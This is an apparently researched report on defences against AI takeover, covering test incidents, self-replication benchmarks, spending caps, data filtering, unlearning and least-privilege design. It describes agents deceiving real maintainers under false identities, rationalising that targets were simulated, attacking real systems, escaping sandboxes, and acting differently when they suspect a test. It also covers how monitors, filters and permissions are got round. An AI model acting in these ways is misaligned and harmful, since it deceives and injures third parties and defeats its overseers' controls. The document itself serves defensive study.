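Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The other five were Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they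 said and what they did.

Any defence that relies on interviewing a model about what it would do can therefore fail, because a model could answer honestly, pass the interview, and still attack during a long, difficult task.

Anthropic ran its own replays, also without real internet access, and varied the point at which they started. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Where the replay started | Change to the record | Result for Mythos 5 |
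|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Its own reasoning noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Record showed that the developers were real | Stopped on its own in 5% |

A reminder of possible harm therefore made a large difference before the attack and almost none once it was under way. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum", which would also explain AISI's findings, because AISI's replays began after the agent had opened an account and contacted the project. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic put the early reminder into the model's own reasoning and AISI put its facts into a summary. Still, both results favour defences that act before an agent has committed to a plan over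 ones that try to correct it halfway through.

In all of these replays, one AI model simulated the outside world for another, and the simulation may have differed from the original setting in ways that affected behaviour. Anthropic also relied on AI classifiers to sort the results and could not check all of them by hand.

### Why the agent did it

The simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to finish an almost impossible task. The faulty instructions clearly made things worse, but they can't be the whole cause. AISI found that in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

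Another possibility is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. A simulated network often contains invented users, so it was reasonable for the agent to wonder whether the maintainer was one of them. But the way it handled the evidence counts against this explanation. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must have a solution and its other options looked blocked.

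Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, even though another model judged that the new evidence pointed to the maintainer being real in 18 of 25 runs.

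AISI's researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion would let it continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made completion seem acceptable, whether or not it was true. Their evidence is indirect because they lack the details of Anthropic's training. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. If they are right, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might find only a sincere-looking account of why an attack is harmless.

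During the original incident, according to Obsolete, the agent wrote "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued. But AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and the false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", Constantin reported. It considered the dishonesty worse than in another test, where Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, but the overreach somewhat less severe, because the agent in AISI's test had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering (deceiving or pressing people into giving access or approval) aimed at real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

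Neither organisation found that the agent wanted power. It was pursuing the goal the testers had given it, and only its methods were unintended. This is worrying because it means an AI can arrive at a mixed attack without any hidden ambition. But it also limits what we can learn from the successful defences, because an AI planning a takeover would have good reason to be more careful. It could approach someone who already trusted it, avoid traffic that sets off alarms, and drop the attempt after the first warning instead of arguing.

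### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic found that newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of its replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to this result, in which case the problem may already be shrinking.

AISI is less sure, because newer Anthropic models more often state in their reasoning that they may be in a test of their alignment. Models that suspect this generally don't attack, but they might behave worse if they thought nobody was checking. AISI found the same problem in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios.

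Anthropic has reported some evidence on how common such suspicions are. Awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

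Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are only four points apart on those figures, yet Opus 5 often attacked in AISI's replays and Opus 5.5 never did, which might suggest that awareness is not the whole explanation. But the audits covered many other situations, and AISI's researchers thought, after reading the Opus 5.5 replays, that suspicion of a test might partly explain its restraint.

Mythos 5.1's results also complicate the optimistic reading. It was one of the newer models that rarely began the attack in Anthropic's replays, but it was also one of the six that often continued the attack in AISI's replays, which started with it already under way. The model may have become better at not starting such an attack without becoming much better at abandoning one already under way. Until someone can distinguish improved alignment from awareness of being tested, a newer model's good results in the replays give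 defenders little reason to relax other safeguards.

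## Keeping money, computing power and helpers out of reach

The agent in AISI's July test needed accounts under false names both to deceive the maintainers as it did and to present its code to them. A defender who cannot tell whether an AI will use persuasion or hard power might therefore try to withhold the resources that both use.

The argument for keeping these resources from an AI has three steps, each only partly true. First, to gain control by either persuasion or hard power, an AI needs more money, computing power, accounts and willing people than it starts with. Second, it can get these only through a fairly small number of places that somebody could monitor, such as cloud companies, banks, online platforms and hiring sites. Third, making those places harder to get through would slow both kinds of takeover.

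### How far resources are a bottleneck

The need for extra resources is clearest in a hard-power takeover. An AI that has copied itself out of a company needs computers to run on, and it has to pay for any robots, laboratory supplies or couriers it uses.

Takeover by persuasion can need far fewer resources than takeover by force. The finance ministry had already given its AI adviser a computer to run on, and the minister read what it wrote, so limits on acquiring resources would have made no difference. Such limits matter more against an AI that starts without a trusted position and has to run many false identities, or fund dozens of ambitious people in the hope that one succeeds.

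Computing power comes closest of all the resources to passing through a few places. The chips that run large AI models cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and most go to big data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in the third quarter of 2026 the chip designer Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing these chips. But some chips are still diverted. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

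An AI might also do without data centres. Anyone can download an "open" model, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at even less powerful hardware, including Android television boxes. They warn that an AI spreading across such devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central point to switch off.

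It would also be very weak. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) reports that 15 of the boxes, at $55 each, together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. Two million such devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, or one fifty-thousandth of what Broadcom shipped in that quarter. A criminal network called Kimwolf reached that size, according to *Claude团队又搞事* from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

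An AI would need about 7 to 15 weeks to spread to 2 million home devices, even with no failures and nobody interfering. At the speed of the television boxes, setting up the software once would take 71 to 150 hours. If every group of 15 boxes set up one more group in that time, reaching 2 million devices would take about 17 doublings. Home devices could help an AI survive, but they would give it little computing power.

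Money and people are harder to watch than chips. Customers can pay an AI in cryptocurrency, and almost anyone with a phone can run an errand for a stranger.

Closing one source of supply also helps only to the extent that the next-best source is worse. An AI that can't rent a server and has to use television boxes is much slower. But if it asks a sympathetic user to rent the server, it loses only the time one conversation takes, and the defender has pushed it from force towards the mixed route. Slowing an attack helps defenders only if they use the extra time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders recognising a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice, and resource limits can give defenders the same kind of time.

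### What models can already obtain

Researchers measure these abilities mostly in studies of self-replication, because a model that copies itself needs somewhere to run and often a way to pay for it. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tests four abilities separately: extracting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The 86 tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In 2025 the team found that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the components.

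AISI later compared models from different years on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, because models did best on the steps that most resource controls guard. The tasks were simplified, though, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order, undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 shows no newer result, so its figures on obtaining money are more than a year old.

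Studies from 2026 focus on AI agents that copy themselves. The security lab Palisade Research had agents exploit flaws in web applications, then install and start a working copy of themselves on the compromised machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-copying program that was released into an isolated network and controlled by a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. The newest study is by Zhou and Freeman.

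| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research, May 2026 | Break into a machine and start a working copy | Opus 4.6, 81%; GPT-5.4, 33%; Qwen3.6-27B, 33%; Qwen3.5-122B, 6–19% |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026 | Spread through 33 machines in seven days | 20.4 machines on average over 15 runs |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Spread a small model to 8 machines | GLM-5.2 reached all 8 in four of five runs, and 7 in the other |

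AI agents' success rate in Palisade's tests rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Copying also looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a self-copying program gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to about 88 per cent of them.

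But not all of this counts as self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the term as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its own weights, without human supervision. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed the weights of a different model, Qwen. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 was spreading a smaller model. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

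A company that hosts the controlling model could cut it off, but that would not help much with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The targets were also easy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that Palisade's machines were intentionally vulnerable, and so was the 33-machine network. According to Huxiu, the network in Anthropic's test could be entered without a password, and the first machine came with the necessary software. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that ordinary measures such as patching, dividing up a network and cancelling stolen passwords still stop the spread. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using these techniques than about an AI acting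 on its own, which is a good reason to take those measures anyway.

Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The forecast extrapolates from a general capability index, which, as Huxiu notes, does not directly measure how often attacks succeed.

None of the three copying studies required a model to pay for anything. The models got their computing power by breaking in, so an identity check or a spending cap would not have affected them.

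### Controls on getting more

Five controls are meant to limit what an AI can obtain from outside an organisation, rather than the permissions it has inside one. Each works better against one kind of takeover, persuasion-led or hard-power, than against the other.

A cloud company can check its customers' identities much as a bank does before opening an account. It asks for documents, confirms that the customer exists and records who rents which machines. This makes it harder for an escaped AI to rent servers under an invented name, and it gives investigators someone to contact when a rented server is used to attack a hospital. The check does little against persuasion, because a model that already talks to officials can keep doing so without renting new servers. In a takeover that combines persuasion and hard power, a person whom the AI has won over can show a genuine passport, and the company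 won't learn from the check that the AI prompted the purchase.

A simpler defence is a spending cap, where the bank or cloud company refuses an agent's payments beyond a set total until a human approves them. The limit should not be stored on a machine that the agent controls, since the agent could edit it. A cap makes takeover by force harder by restricting how many servers an AI can rent and how much equipment it can order. It also restricts spending on advertising, bribes and wages, but it does little to stop an AI adviser from persuading people through conversation, which requires almost no money.

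A cap can also stop an agent when other defences have not, as the token budget did in the worst run of AISI's July test. Caps catch ordinary mistakes too, such as a programmer forgetting to turn off a hundred servers. A company that sets its cap well above its normal bills gives up very little, so this control is close to strictly no-regret. But it depends on the identity check, because an AI that can open 50 accounts, each with a cap of $100,000, can spend $5 million.

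Limits on opening accounts and hiring people help most against persuasion. A company can forbid its AI agents to open outside accounts without a named employee's approval, and platforms can restrict the number of accounts per phone number. Both make it harder for an AI to invent people who appear to agree with it. Hiring sites could require a named human client and tell workers when an AI is giving the instructions. This would also help against force, because a courier or laboratory technician who knows an AI is involved might ask what a parcel is for. It would not stop a helper who knows and approves.

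*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar control on the agents themselves. Owners would have to register every copy as soon as an agent makes it, and they could be liable for what unregistered copies do. Registered agents could also have a duty to report any unregistered ones they meet. An escaping AI would ignore the registration rule, but its lack of registration would then be grounds for suspicion. The reporting duty is harder to rely on because it depends on agents informing on each other, and some agents in AISI's test shared accounts instead.

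An outbound network limit lets a machine connect only to approved addresses, and can restrict how much data leaves it. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, sending them out would take 1,000 days. This limit is probably the strongest of the five defences against force, because it obstructs both copying and hacking. It also stops an agent from emailing strangers. But the agent's regular users still read what it writes, and one of them could carry a file out of the building.

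These limits fail if someone sets them up wrongly. In one set of tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It would be sensible to try to reach the internet from inside the test machine before running an agent on it.

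An alert on unexplained computing use compares what an organisation's machines are doing with the jobs its staff have accounted for. It can reveal a hidden copy of a model or an unauthorised training run, and also catches thieves who mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. It is nearly useless against persuasion, because a manipulative conversation uses no more computing power than an honest one.

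### An AI that already has what it needs

An AI inside a laboratory could divert computing power the laboratory already has, so identity checks at cloud companies would be irrelevant. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One ten-thousandth of that would be worth about $1 million, and a discrepancy that small might be mistaken for waste.

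The usual reply is that an AI with computing power inside a laboratory must still send something out or get people to act for it before it can control anything outside, so outbound limits and rules on accounts and hiring still apply. That seems right for an AI that wants to take over banks or power stations. It is less convincing if the AI's first aim is to control the laboratory, or if agents schedule the laboratory's computing jobs, because the same agent could then misuse the machines and write the explanation for their use.

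People may also give an AI resources willingly, and some already do for ordinary reasons. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as moving assets, rather than only read or analyse data.

An identity check doesn't stop an owner from funding their own agent, but a spending cap can, because it limits the amount even when the owner is willing to pay more. The cap doesn't help if the owner can also raise it, so the authority to raise it should belong to someone who does not work with the AI.

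Lawful earning is the hardest case. Suppose an AI writes software for clients, saves the fees and rents more servers. A small business does the same, and nobody may be able to tell the two apart until the AI spends its savings on something harmful. Such an AI might not be unusual. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

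Defenders could look at what an agent accumulates instead of judging each payment. For example, a rule might require every agent to hand its surplus to its human owner each month, so that it could earn money without building up reserves. Honest businesses would lose some flexibility. Like other resource limits, the rule would be weakest against a patient AI with a cooperative owner. It would fail if the owner stopped reading the accounts or gave the money back, and little would then distinguish a business from preparation for a takeover.

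### What falling prices do to a spending cap

A spending cap fixed in dollars gets looser every year as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8 per cent of the original (0.53⁴), roughly a 13-fold fall.

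At that rate, a $100,000 cap would let an AI buy next year what costs $1.3 million today. If the rate holds for a second year, the AI could buy what costs $16.9 million today. To keep its purchasing power the same, the owner would have to cut the cap to about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two.

One of Roodman and Bye's examples shows an even faster fall in price. In January 2025, a model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question, so $100,000 would have paid for about 333,000 answers. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, so the same money would have paid for 250 million answers.

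Spending caps loosen fastest for the newest abilities, which defenders have had the least time to study. The cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year by the time the level is two years old. Next year, $100,000 would buy as much of a brand-new ability as $7.5 million buys today, but only as much of a two-year-old ability as $470,000 buys today.

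Roodman and Bye warn against treating their figures as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. It also finds that the cost of running the most advanced models of the day has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

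These trends have opposite effects on a cap. Breaking into a neglected television box takes a fixed level of ability, so it gets cheaper every year and the cap protects less. To outwit a bank that keeps buying the latest AI for its own security, an attacker may need the latest AI too, in which case a fixed cap becomes more restrictive over time. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect should plan for the cheaper one and review the cap at least every quarter.

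The 13-fold figure also applies only to the AI's thinking. Couriers' wages and the price of laboratory equipment are not falling nearly that fast, and neither is the difficulty of finding a real person to put their name on a bank account. A limit on what an AI can spend on people and equipment will therefore stay useful for much longer than a limit on computing, so it makes sense to set the two separately.

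## Limiting skills, tools and permissions

Controls on money, computing power and accounts limit what an AI can get from outside an organisation, but not what it has from the start. Anyone who sets up an AI agent makes three separate choices about what it starts with: the model's skills, its tools, and what each tool may access. For example, a model may know how to write database commands, but its owner decides whether to connect it to the company's database, and an administrator then decides whether it can read one table or change every record.

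Tools and permissions are part of the system a model runs on, so limits on them no longer apply to a copy that escapes to a rented server. A missing skill would still hold that copy back, because skills are part of the model itself. For an AI that stays where its owner put it, permissions are much easier to check than skills. An administrator can read a list of permissions in minutes, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it is able to do.

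### Keeping a skill out of the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "capability limitation" for changes to a model or its training that prevent it from having a dangerous ability. It distinguishes this from "behavioural alignment", which leaves the ability in place and tries to stop anyone from getting the model to use it.

The most direct way to limit a capability is to filter the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical words in the training text, and the training process skipped them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, with no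 noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents instead reduced medical ability only about as much as a 30-fold cut in computing power would.

A recent test on an actually dangerous subject found that filtering training data works but is easy to undo. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and left all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. AISI, whose researchers took part, published a summary in October 2026.

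In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and a perfect ranking of the mutations scored 1. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The filter therefore reduced performance on almost nothing except viral proteins, and the reduction was greater for larger models.

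The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, less than $80 of computing restored nearly all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but the team trained only one model of each kind. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the missing data, most of which is public.

Undoing a filter no longer requires much expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to reverse the filtering of a published genome model in a weekend. GovAI thinks the risk from that model is probably low, because other public models are already better.

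Filters on language models are not much more expensive to reverse. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took up to 10,000 steps of further training to undo, far more than earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a search tool supplied it, so giving a filtered model open web access partly undoes the filtering.

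In all these experiments, the attacker is a person who has the model's weights. An AI agent inside a company normally can't access its own weights, so it couldn't use the $80 method unless it could copy them and start a training run. Filtering is therefore a reasonable defence as long as permissions keep the agent away from the training machines. It is weakest in an AI laboratory that lets agents run training jobs.

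### Removing a skill after training

Developers sometimes discover a dangerous skill only after training a model. They can then try "unlearning", which adjusts the trained model to suppress the skill. Proud and Fram (*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) tested several unlearning methods on harmless skills and found none that was both selective and lasting.

One experiment tested whether a model could lose its ability to program in Perl without harm to its skill in two other languages, Python and Bash. Editing all the model's layers at once cut the share of Perl problems it solved from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six training steps, too suddenly to stop at a chosen point. In three of five later runs, Bash performance fell too far before Perl reached the target. Editing a single layer worked cleanly in all five runs, but training on just eight examples then restored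 at least half the lost performance.

They also trained a model to refuse geography questions. It refused all 159, but when it had to judge a list of possible answers, it picked the right one 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model. A tester who asked only direct questions would have thought the knowledge was gone.

Some of the edits disappeared when the researchers saved the model in the lower-precision number format that companies normally use for released models, because rounding erased small changes. A developer therefore has to test the exact version it will release. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities, and reports its conclusion that unlearning mainly hides knowledge.

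A newer approach trains a model so that skills can be removed later. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and directed what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one rare programming language mostly into separate modules. Switching off a module removed most of that skill and left the rest nearly intact. The effect was close to that of data filtering, and the removal withstood retraining better than unlearning did. One training run produced a model that could serve five groups of users with different needs, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

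A company could then give the cybersecurity module only to its security team. This would help where filtering alone can't, because the same knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. But Roland and colleagues tested models of at most 5 billion parameters, and their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens. The switch for each module is also another permission that an AI might steal or persuade someone to grant.

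Filters use a separate classifier to block dangerous content going into or coming out of a model, but they leave the model's skills in place. According to Epoch AI, 95 per cent of the leading language models in its survey of AI used in biology have safeguards, and they rely heavily on this kind of filtering. A developer can update a filter in a day without retraining the model. But the filter protects only the developer's own service, so a stolen copy of the model runs without it. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate prompts that get past the filters of the best-defended systems.

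### Whether persuasion can be removed

All these methods need a way to separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones. This is fairly easy with viruses, because a developer can identify the viral proteins and leave them out. Persuasion is much harder to separate, because people use it when they explain, teach, advise or negotiate, and examples of it appear throughout ordinary writing.

The persuasion experiments suggest that much of what makes a model persuasive also makes it helpful. In the study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75 per cent among models with only their developers' own training. The most persuasive models were mostly those that quickly supplied a lot of relevant information, which users also want from an assistant.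 Removing that ability would make the model much less useful.

Persuasive skill would also be easy to restore after removal. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small open model on a collection of persuasive arguments and showed its texts to American participants. These texts changed people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts the model wrote before that training. The researchers had already trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write such texts. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training a model on harmless persuasion also made it try to persuade people more often on harmful topics. A company that customises a model to write sales messages might therefore restore the skill by accident.

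Deception is a narrower target. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied cases in which a model answered a question correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure, such as instructions to please the user. They trained two models to detect the pressure and still answer honestly. Deception fell from 50–67 per cent of test cases to 1–2.5 per cent.

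Simpler training methods also reduced deception, but the models began to ignore instructions in general, including harmless requests and requests to keep secrets. The better method avoided this, but ten training steps on deceptive examples could still restore most of the deception. When the models were made to resist that attack, they again lost some of their ability to use instructions properly.

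Removing deception would help against an adviser that lies to gain authority. It wouldn't stop one that says only true things, chosen to favour its own plan, or one that people obey because it is usually right. Nobody has shown how to remove persuasive skill without removing much of what makes an assistant useful, so planners should assume that any capable model has that skill.

A planner can limit how the AI uses its persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the limit on length and speed that removed the AI's advantage over the debaters also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower. Those losses matter much more for a tutor or a research assistant than for an agent that only needs to ask a manager to approve a payment. A 50-word limit on such requests would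 therefore do little harm even if it proved unnecessary, though the agent would still be about as persuasive as a coached debater.

### Narrowing one agent's permissions

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its current task needs. Security engineers have recommended this since at least the 1970s. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. The quickest way to set it up is to let it log in as the finance manager, but this gives the agent far more permissions than it needs. The table compares these broad permissions with a narrow set.

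| | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Everything the manager can open | Today's invoices and purchase orders, read-only |
| Supplier records | Read and edit | Read-only |
| Payments | Any amount to any account | Prepare payments of up to £5,000 to suppliers on file; a person releases them |
| Messages | Email anyone as the manager | A 50-word query form to the accounts team, marked as coming from an AI |
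| Code and web | Run any program, visit any site | Neither |
| Login | The manager's password, with no expiry date | Its own key, which expires after 30 minutes |

With the broad grant, the agent could replace a supplier's bank details with those of an account it controls, pay itself, download hacking tools and try the manager's password on other systems. It could also read years of the manager's email to learn who trusts whom, then write to any of those people in the manager's name. The narrow grant blocks all of this and still lets the agent do its job, though the agent could still try to persuade people through the query form.

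The hospital can find the narrow set by listing the steps in paying one ordinary invoice, granting the agent only what those steps require, and seeing what fails over the next few weeks. Each addition should need a reason and an owner. Staff will have to handle unusual invoices themselves, which takes some time, but the hospital will be better protected against fraud, software errors and anyone who steals the agent's login. For a hospital that has suffered from any of these, those benefits alone may well justify the change.

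Short-lived credentials limit how long someone can use access gained through a mistake or theft. A credential, such as a password or digital key, proves to a computer that a user is allowed in. If the agent's key leaks at 9.10 and expires at 9.30, a thief has 20 minutes to use it, whereas a password that never expires might work for years. This helps only if the agent can't renew the key at will, so the system that issues keys should issue one only for a batch of invoices that a person has scheduled.

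Expiry dates also help against the mixed route, as in the earlier example of the engineer and the urgent repair. If every exception to a security rule ends automatically after an hour, the engineer doesn't have to remember to withdraw it, and the AI has to ask for access again. An hour may still be long enough for a fast attack, so the exception should also cover only the machine that needs the repair.

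Dividing a system into separate compartments keeps a failure in one from spreading to the others. The hospital could have one agent read incoming invoices, which come from strangers and might contain hidden instructions. A second agent would prepare payments from a few checked fields, such as the supplier's number and the amount. An attacker who gained control of the first agent would then have no access to money. Neither agent should be able to open the other's files, and the payroll system should be on a network that neither can reach.

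Compartments give less protection against persuasion, because an agent may need very little information to work out whom it is dealing with. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had run in a sandbox, a sealed environment for untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Agents that advise people should therefore have no access to those people's private messages or staff records, even when that access poses no technical danger.

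### Four tests that were not isolated

Isolating a model protects only if the isolation actually works. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four happened in the simulations mentioned earlier, which were meant to be offline but were connected to the internet because of a configuration error. As in AISI's July test, each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

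| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and took login details and several hundred rows of data | Recognised the company as real in all four runs and continued |
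| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest incident took place in January, but nobody noticed the open connection until July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own escape. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then found a fourth in August among transcripts the review had missed. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks.

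Telling the models they were offline probably made things worse. Anthropic thinks they might have behaved differently if the instructions had said they were online, and that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept them off the internet. Such instructions give a model useful information, but only the network settings can stop it from reaching the internet.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows how narrow credentials could limit an attack. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installed new packages to scan them for malware. The malicious package stole login details from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to enter one of the company's databases. If those details had worked only for the scanner, or had expired when the scan ended, the attack would probably have gone no further.

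In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this in September, after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, but also that a model should behave properly when isolation fails.

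Output filters would have been a useful second barrier. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied closely, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.

Isolation can fail even when it is configured correctly. In the escape that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An organisation that relies on isolation therefore needs at least two barriers that don't share a weakness, such as a sandbox on the machine and a network block that a different team sets up and tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments built by the same partner, Irregular, so one misunderstanding about internet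 access affected them all. AI can also help find configuration errors, and in July 2026 AISI described using leading models to search its own research platform for them.

### Asking someone who has permission

Suppose the hospital's narrow permissions all work, and the invoice agent is trying to get £40,000 paid to an account that is not on file. It can't make the payment itself, so it writes in the query form that the supplier has changed banks and is holding back a delivery of dialysis supplies, and requests a manual payment before noon. A clerk with the authority to make such payments sends the money.

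Least privilege limits what an AI agent can do directly, but not what it can persuade someone else to do, so it protects much better against force than against persuasion. If an agent persuades a hospital clerk to make a payment, for example, no technical control has failed. Both stayed within their permissions, and the hospital's records show an ordinary payment by an authorised employee.

The agent might also ask another AI agent with wider permissions to act for it. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on behalf of another a "confused deputy". The usual remedy is to make a request carry the permissions of whoever started it. If the invoice agent asks the hospital's treasury agent for a payment, the treasury agent may then do only what the invoice agent could have done itself. This can work well between programs, but not on the clerk, who can decide the payment is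 a good idea and make it in their own name.

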